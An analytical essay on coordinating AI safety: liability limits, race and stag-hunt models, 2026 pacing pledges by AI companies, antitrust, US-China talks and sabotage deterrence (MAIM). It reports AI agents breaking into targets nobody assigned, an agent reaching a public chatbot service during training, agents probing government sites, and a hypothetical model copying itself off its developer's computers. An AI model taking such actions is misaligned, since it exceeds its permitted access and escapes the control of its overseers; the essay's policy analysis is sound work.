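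| 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million | Cancels it |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $0.5 million | Runs the test |

In the first two cases, the developer makes the decision that is best for everyone taken together. In the third, it goes ahead even though the expected harm is ten times the benefit, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

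Liability also gives this developer too little reason to make the test safer. If a precaution lowers the chance of harm by Δp, the harm is L and the developer's assets are A, the most it will spend on the precaution is

Δp × min(L, A).

Halving the risk in the third case would be worth $50 million to society as a whole, but the developer would pay no more than $250,000 for it.

A government could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that expected to pay $20 billion after a disaster would charge for that risk in advance, and it might insist on better safeguards before covering a test. But insurers' funds are limited too, and it is hard to price a kind of disaster that has never happened. After a near miss, courts could also charge developers more than the actual damage, on the grounds that the incident exposed others to something much worse. That would help only if minor incidents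 came before the catastrophe and somebody noticed them.

In the worst cases, nobody could collect damages. The company that built a runaway system might no longer exist, and a catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill the people they were meant to compensate. The threat of a lawsuit would then deter developers no better than partners' threats to leave after a catastrophe, so an authority would have to require safeguards or refuse permission before the test. A regulator in Canberra could do this for developers working in Australia but would struggle to stop a test in another country.

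## Promises by AI companies to slow down together

Developers can choose to stop even where no regulator can make them. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have promised some form of restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

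Anthropic wrote the policy itself, so it could also rewrite it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes a similar provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. In both cases, the company's level of caution depends on what its rivals do.

### Why a company that wants to slow down may not

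In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained why a company might take more risk than it would like. Responsible development means testing systems thoroughly, delaying their release until they are safe enough and abandoning projects that fail. This takes time, which matters most when the first company to build a system can lock in customers and hire scarce talent. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so there may be no advantage to being first, which would give companies less reason to hurry.

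Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, lawsuits and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers cannot judge how safe a model is and no company could pay for the largest losses.

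Suppose one AI company cuts its safety work to move faster. This raises its chance of winning the race, so its rivals cut their own safety work to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with more dangerous systems. They can repeat this until winning is barely worth the risk.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI system, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

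Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts its precautions and wins whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can choose at most

s = Δ/e,

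or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.5, or the lead doubles, s rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. Anthropic's February policy follows the same reasoning, since a company with a long lead can afford to pause.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A leader that discovers a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

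The model assumes that the race has a single winner and that the teams cannot make agreements. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might instead be an endless race to stay ahead. Companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small. But because they would interact repeatedly, each could respond to another's restraint with restraint of its own. If one sudden advance could settle the race, they would have much less reason to cooperate.

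### What the companies promised in 2026

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them.

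He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so he believed spending a year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators and had not yet promised to slow down.

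Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and a post by Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, saying "Dario is right". Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea.

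But the four may not have meant the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave much of the danger in place, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

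Even the promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, shortly after one of its agents got access to a public chatbot service during a training task. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause did not depend on what rivals did, but OpenAI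 alone would decide when to end it.

These pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down without assurance that its rivals will do the same. However, OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and faced investigations and possible lawsuits, so it had private reasons to stop. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence that a company would stop for long when its systems seemed to be working.

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board check that the controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method.

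*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord imposes no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' view that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. None of the accord's four layers of control limits the pace of development or requires Nvidia, which makes the chips many developers depend on, to stop supplying a company that breaks its commitments.

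### The proposals of 30 November

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limiting the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams reports that under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could also block models that failed their safety tests.

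Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was a real if modest sacrifice, and Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted it. Amodei still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgement.

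Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

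The proposal left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had been more specific on these points, suggesting that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, backed by an international authority that could inspect their work.

The 2026 proposal does include a measure of progress, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower number means better prediction. To calculate it, a researcher takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, multiplies these probabilities together, takes the nth root for a text of n words, and divides 1 by the result. If the model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it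 had been choosing among four equally likely words.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress in a 22 November essay, Anews reports. He concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

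A shared measure would still give developers a clear figure to coordinate on, as the chip target did for Barrett and Dannenberg's students, though nobody knows at what perplexity people would lose control of a model. Each company would also learn from the published figures how close its rivals are, which is a drawback in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Developers would be safer with reliable information about one another's precautions than with information about capabilities alone.

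### Whether the race is a stag hunt

All these proposals assume that companies would slow down if they could count on the others to do the same, which would make the race a stag hunt. Suppose that slowing down is worth 4 to a company if all its rivals slow down too, and nothing if even one of them races. Racing is worth 3 if all the rivals slow down, and 2 otherwise. If p is the chance that all the rivals slow down, the expected value of slowing down is 4p and that of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore at least as good as racing when p is two thirds or more.

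This takes more trust than it may seem. If a company has three rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 73 per cent, which is enough. With four rivals, the chance is 66 per cent, which is slightly too low. The rivals are making the same calculation, so if one company doubts a fourth competitor, the others may have reason to doubt that company.

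Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, one of which is trust. If a company were 95 per cent sure, instead of 90, that each of its four rivals would slow down, the chance that all four would do so would rise from 66 to 81 per cent. The other four conditions change the payoffs, so companies need less trust to cooperate.

| Condition | Change in the example | Chance that all rivals pace must be at least |
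|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 67% |
| Larger shared gains | Pacing together pays 5, not 4 | 50% |
| Less exposure to cheating | Pacing while a rival races pays 1, not 0 | 50% |
| Less advantage from cheating | Racing while all others pace pays 2, not 3 | 50% |
| Larger shared losses | Racing while a rival races pays 1, not 2 | 50% |

At 50 per cent, a company that trusted each rival at 90 per cent could cooperate with as many as six of them.

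But if racing alone yields 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust does not help. A company that is certain its rivals will pace gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing, and it also does better by racing if one of them races.

OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company could make this complaint in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma it would want common standards, since it gets 4 if everyone has to pace and only 2 if everyone races. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a company would hold back when it was already sure the others would, and no frontier developer has yet been in that position.

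Whether a company will keep a promise to slow down probably depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects 5.4 from racing alone, and one that puts it at 40 per cent expects 3.6. If slowing down together is worth something between those two figures, the first company will race however much it trusts the others, while the second would rather slow down if the others do. Recursive self-improvement gives companies more reason to race and more reason to slow down, because it increases both the reward for racing alone and the danger.

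The frontier developers may therefore be playing different games, and a single developer that thinks the danger is small is enough to make cooperation fail for the rest. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that commercial rivals will hold back at all, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. At most, the race is a stag hunt only for companies that think racing alone is very dangerous.

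### Recruits who choose the careful company

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. He tells new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

This is partner choice, and it is likely to work better with researchers than with customers, because skilled researchers are scarce and know more about what companies do. But recruits can reward only the practices they can see, and companies can adopt the easy ones and still race. Leaving is also a weak sanction, because the company can carry on without those who leave. Singh reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left around the time of the September essay, warning about a race to build machines smarter than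 people.

### Telling rivals what one would do

If developers are in a stag hunt, they need to know what the others will do when something goes wrong. Mengesha argues that they cannot learn this from one another's safety policies. The policies set out when a company must strengthen its own safeguards, but include little about how companies should respond together when prevention fails. For example, if a model copied itself out of its developer's computers but could not improve itself, the other developers would not know whether to shut down similar models, and might not discuss the question until the crisis was under way.

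Preparing for such cases is itself a public good, because a company that commits itself in advance gives up some freedom and bargaining power, while everyone benefits from a better response. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in scenarios written by an independent panel. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

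Companies might file plans they did not intend to follow, so Mengesha also suggests that they post bonds, which they would forfeit if they did not follow through. A bond could turn the prisoner's dilemma above back into a stag hunt. If a company had promised to pace as long as its rivals did and would lose 2 by breaking that promise, racing alone would yield 3 instead of 5. If a rival raced first, the promise would no longer apply and the company would keep its bond, but somebody would have to establish who had raced first.

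Mengesha thinks that transparency without any legal commitment might substantially improve coordination. That is plausible for emergencies, when most companies want to stop the same runaway system, but less so for the pace of development, because a company that reveals its plans may only help its rivals beat it.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Antitrust law might still prevent companies that trust one another from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, if competitors agree solely to limit output, courts treat the agreement as illegal in itself, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering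 society's defence that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement among AI companies to slow development with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement would be much easier to defend in court, but it would leave each company as unsure as before about whether its rivals were racing. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

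There are good legal reasons to keep companies from cooperating. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, and that customers benefit because the companies fail to solve it. A race to cut safety, by contrast, harms the public as well as the companies. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a given agreement prevented a price war or a race to cut safety, and some agreements could both reduce risk and raise prices.

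Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A law that limited every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with competitors. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary pacing. He wants companies to work together on standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass.

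### The case against slowing down

Some critics see the plan as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepts a burden so that governments will impose it on competitors less able to bear it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A new company could hardly afford that average of $200 million a year, though a law could require less of smaller developers.

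In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower AI development.

These are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the rules, but they do not show that the danger is unreal. DuPont also stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and those limits were still needed to protect the ozone layer. Il Foglio's objection to the evidence is stronger. It complains that Amodei did not explain how he arrived at his forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The July agents were also working with some safeguards switched off. Their behaviour is a reason to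 take the risk seriously, but it does not show how soon a catastrophe could happen.

Others doubt that the companies mean what they propose, or that the proposals would work. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who liked much of Amodei's second essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought that the proposed waiting periods would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make reckless development look safe.

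A more difficult objection is that careful companies that slow down may let careless ones take the lead. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20 per cent risk. If the careful company withdraws, the rival builds its system first and the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays, each company has an even chance of being first, but competition makes both hurry, which raises their risks. Staying is safer than withdrawing if the risks rise to 10 and 24 per cent, an average of 17 per cent, but more dangerous if they rise to 15 and 30 per cent, an average of 22.5 per cent.

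Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but believes that Anthropic's influence on others has made up for this. Every developer has an interest in believing the same about itself. The objection to slowing down also applies mainly to a company that does so alone, since a company need not give up its lead if its rivals slow down too.

American companies could all slow down and still lose ground to Chinese ones. Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of American models, so that the United States has time to spare. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a longer lead allows more caution only if it does not create too much hostility. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's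 *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's level of safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. If the two countries instead reduced their enmity to 0.25 and the lead stayed at 0.2, the level of safety would rise to 0.8.

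## The US-China dialogue and the threat of sabotage

The United States and China could try to make AI development safer without waiting for a treaty among all countries. They could agree on limits, or each could threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to build an AI system that would let it dominate its rivals. Because only two countries are involved, neither can rely on many others to do the work.

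### Two texts of one agreement

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

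Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed, when Trump visited China in May 2026, that their governments would talk about AI again. In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. At the end of Xi's visit, each government published its own text of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

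| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

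"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Apart from the name, the texts barely differ. They commit the two countries only to exchanging views and setting up the channel.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

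The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, China might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, so they could use the channel even while racing each other. But a government that reports an incident reveals a weakness to its rival, and it may prefer to wait, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. It would also first have to learn of the incident from the company responsible.

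Discussing the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that nothing he outlined committed either country to slow AI development.

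### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of a two-day summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved.

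No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to the American broadcaster VOA. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one includes a military rule.

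An unwritten rule can last if each side can see when the other breaks it. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Without monitoring, neither country can respond to a breach in kind. The rule would also not address the case of a company that lost control of a model during training.

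Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump added that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, so later talks may go further. The governments have so far announced no limit on AI development, no inspections and no penalty for a country that breaks its commitments.

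The United States could offer China better access to chips in return for verifiable limits. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Bessent presents such controls as part of staying ahead, so China cannot expect them to ease if it makes its own models safer. Such an offer may also lose value over time. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips the United States lets them buy because they were building up their own chip industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

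Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, their fourth meeting of 2026. Regular meetings give each side a reason to keep its word. But Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A new trade dispute could end the AI talks, much as a change of president ended the Geneva channel.

### Why fear of disaster may not stop a race

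An agreement to keep talking leaves both countries free to race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that they will race even when each expects to end up worse off. His model has two identical states trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Each state can either deploy its system or wait, and the game ends when one deploys.

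Suppose that the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, V, and that building the system costs I. The system works safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The state that deploys first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

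For example, suppose the prize is 100, building the system costs 10, the chance that it is safe is 80 per cent and the loss from a disaster is 1,000. Being first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, while being second is worth −200. Each state therefore hurries to be first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here 12.5 to 262.5, the "suicide region".

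The race gets worse if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. If a state thinks the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, it values coming second at −300, and its advantage from going first rises from 70 to 170. The worse the possible disaster, the more reason it then has to hurry. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself slow the race and might speed it up.

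However, the disaster cancels out only if each state assumes that the other will deploy. If neither does, both get 0, which is better than −130, so this part of the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a state is certain to deploy first if it acts now, but if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability p. Waiting is worth −200p, so the state should wait if p is below 65 per cent. If the loss from the disaster were 10,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold would rise to 96.5 per cent. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a state that is not yet convinced its rival will deploy.

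Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. That is too pessimistic for a stag hunt, where assurance that the other side will pause may be enough. He accepts that reliable monitoring would let the leader be careful while its rival was far behind. Near the end of the race, however, a state that learned through monitoring that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

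Assurance is not enough if the prize is so large that a state expects to gain by deploying. With a prize of 300, being first is worth 30 in the example, so a state that would get nothing by waiting will deploy even if it is sure that the rival won't. Tan suggests sharing the prize, since a state that is certain of half has no reason to hurry. He also suggests making the state that deploys pay for a disaster. In the example, it would take the other state's loss fully into account only if it faced a penalty of 1,000 on top of its own loss, and no court could collect such a sum from a great power after a global disaster. (Tan's formula gives a required penalty of zero when the winner takes everything, but this contradicts his other equations and is probably a mistake.)

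### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage would penalise a state before the disaster rather than after it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects the other to retaliate.

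Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasoned that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether or not the project went well. If it succeeded, the state could dominate them, and if the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to seize a decisive lead. The three thought the leading powers were already in roughly this position and needed to make it more stable.

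Unlike most ways of supplying a public good, sabotage may be worth the expense to one state acting alone. Let B be the loss the state expects if the rival's project goes ahead, q the chance that sabotage stops it and c the cost of sabotage. Let e be the chance that the attack leads to war and W what the war would cost the state. Sabotage is worthwhile if

qB > c + eW.

If B is 50, q is 60 per cent and c is 5, sabotage is worth 25 to the state before it counts the danger of war. If a war would mean a loss of 500 for the state, a 6 per cent chance of one is enough to make sabotage a bad choice, but at 4 per cent the state would still gain 5. Other countries would be protected without contributing, as they would if one country deflected an asteroid. But if the war would also mean a loss of 2,000 for the rest of the world, a 4 per cent chance of it would impose an expected loss of 80 on people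 who had no say in the attack. They might gain more than that if the attack stopped the project, but the state can go ahead without finding out whether they would.

A state's willingness to sabotage a rival's project may not be enough to deter the rival. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the rival, which must spend 10 on the project whether or not it succeeds. With a 60 per cent chance of successful sabotage, the rival still has an expected gain of 30, so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If each successful attack also led to retaliation that inflicted a further loss of 50, a success rate above 60 per cent would be enough.

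A state also has to know when to strike. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but their size does not show what the computers inside are doing. Hendrycks and his co-authors count on espionage to find out, since AI companies employ thousands of people and guard their secrets far less well than weapons laboratories do. That is plausible for ordinary projects, but in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to find out what its own agents were doing, and a foreign spy might miss the same signs. A state that feared sabotage would also move its work to secret, heavily guarded sites, where outside safety researchers could not see it.

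One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, because of what its rival might do later. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticised the analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the kind of war that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent. MAIM's supporters reply that states can start with covert cyberattacks, agree on which responses are proportionate and build data centres far from cities. These measures would make a small attack less likely to grow into a war, but covert attacks are the easiest to mistake for something else.

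It is also unclear what would justify an attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, and that this uncertainty increases the pressure to strike early. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja proposed drawing the line at recursive self-improvement with hardly any human help, and having states discuss it beforehand. The dialogue would be a natural place for that discussion. But companies automate their research gradually, so two governments could agree on the line and still disagree about whether someone had crossed it. As in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, each side would be tempted to go a little further.

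Finally, a developer can spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of a trained model elsewhere, so destroying one data centre would only delay the project. Supporters of MAIM answer that the most ambitious projects will still need enormous amounts of concentrated computing power, which takes years to rebuild, and that rivals can attack more than once. Their argument holds as long as the decisive step needs a great deal of computing. If better methods let a smaller cluster do the same work, sabotage would become less effective just as more countries became able to take that step.

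### When two countries are enough

Two countries could contain the risk on their own if they controlled nearly all the capacity to build dangerous systems. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their sample, and China 15 per cent. The sample covered only a small part of the world's total, but it suggests that a deal between the two countries would include most of the largest projects. To keep others from catching up, they would also need help from the Netherlands, where ASML makes chip-printing machines, and Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

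Each government would also have to restrain its own companies. The US government has so far asked for promises about oversight rather than limits on the pace of development. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies in the September accord will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If Trump promised Xi a limit on development, he would have to find a legal way to make American companies obey it.

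A deal would also have to cover openly released models. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months, though the gap may have changed since then. With a three-month lag, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a company's private model in January could be available to everyone by April, and nobody could then recall the copies.

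If the two countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably take much longer than the three-month lag to catch up, provided that the deal also limited open releases. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so a deal that bound those companies would remove a major source of new ones and leave other developers with fewer leading models to learn from. Brookings lists open models among the issues that the dialogue still has to address. The United States has its own reason to raise the subject, since Bessent has blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* also combines deterrence with non-proliferation, because a threat to bomb data centres does not deter a terrorist group with a downloaded model.

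Even if no other country could follow, a deal that suited the two powers might protect everyone else too little. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If the benefits of a precaution were spread evenly over the world's population, the two governments would take it only if it cost them less than about a fifth of what it was worth to humanity. If a precaution was worth 100 to the world and cost the two powers 30, they would turn it down because they would get back only about 20, although the rest of the world would gain about 80.

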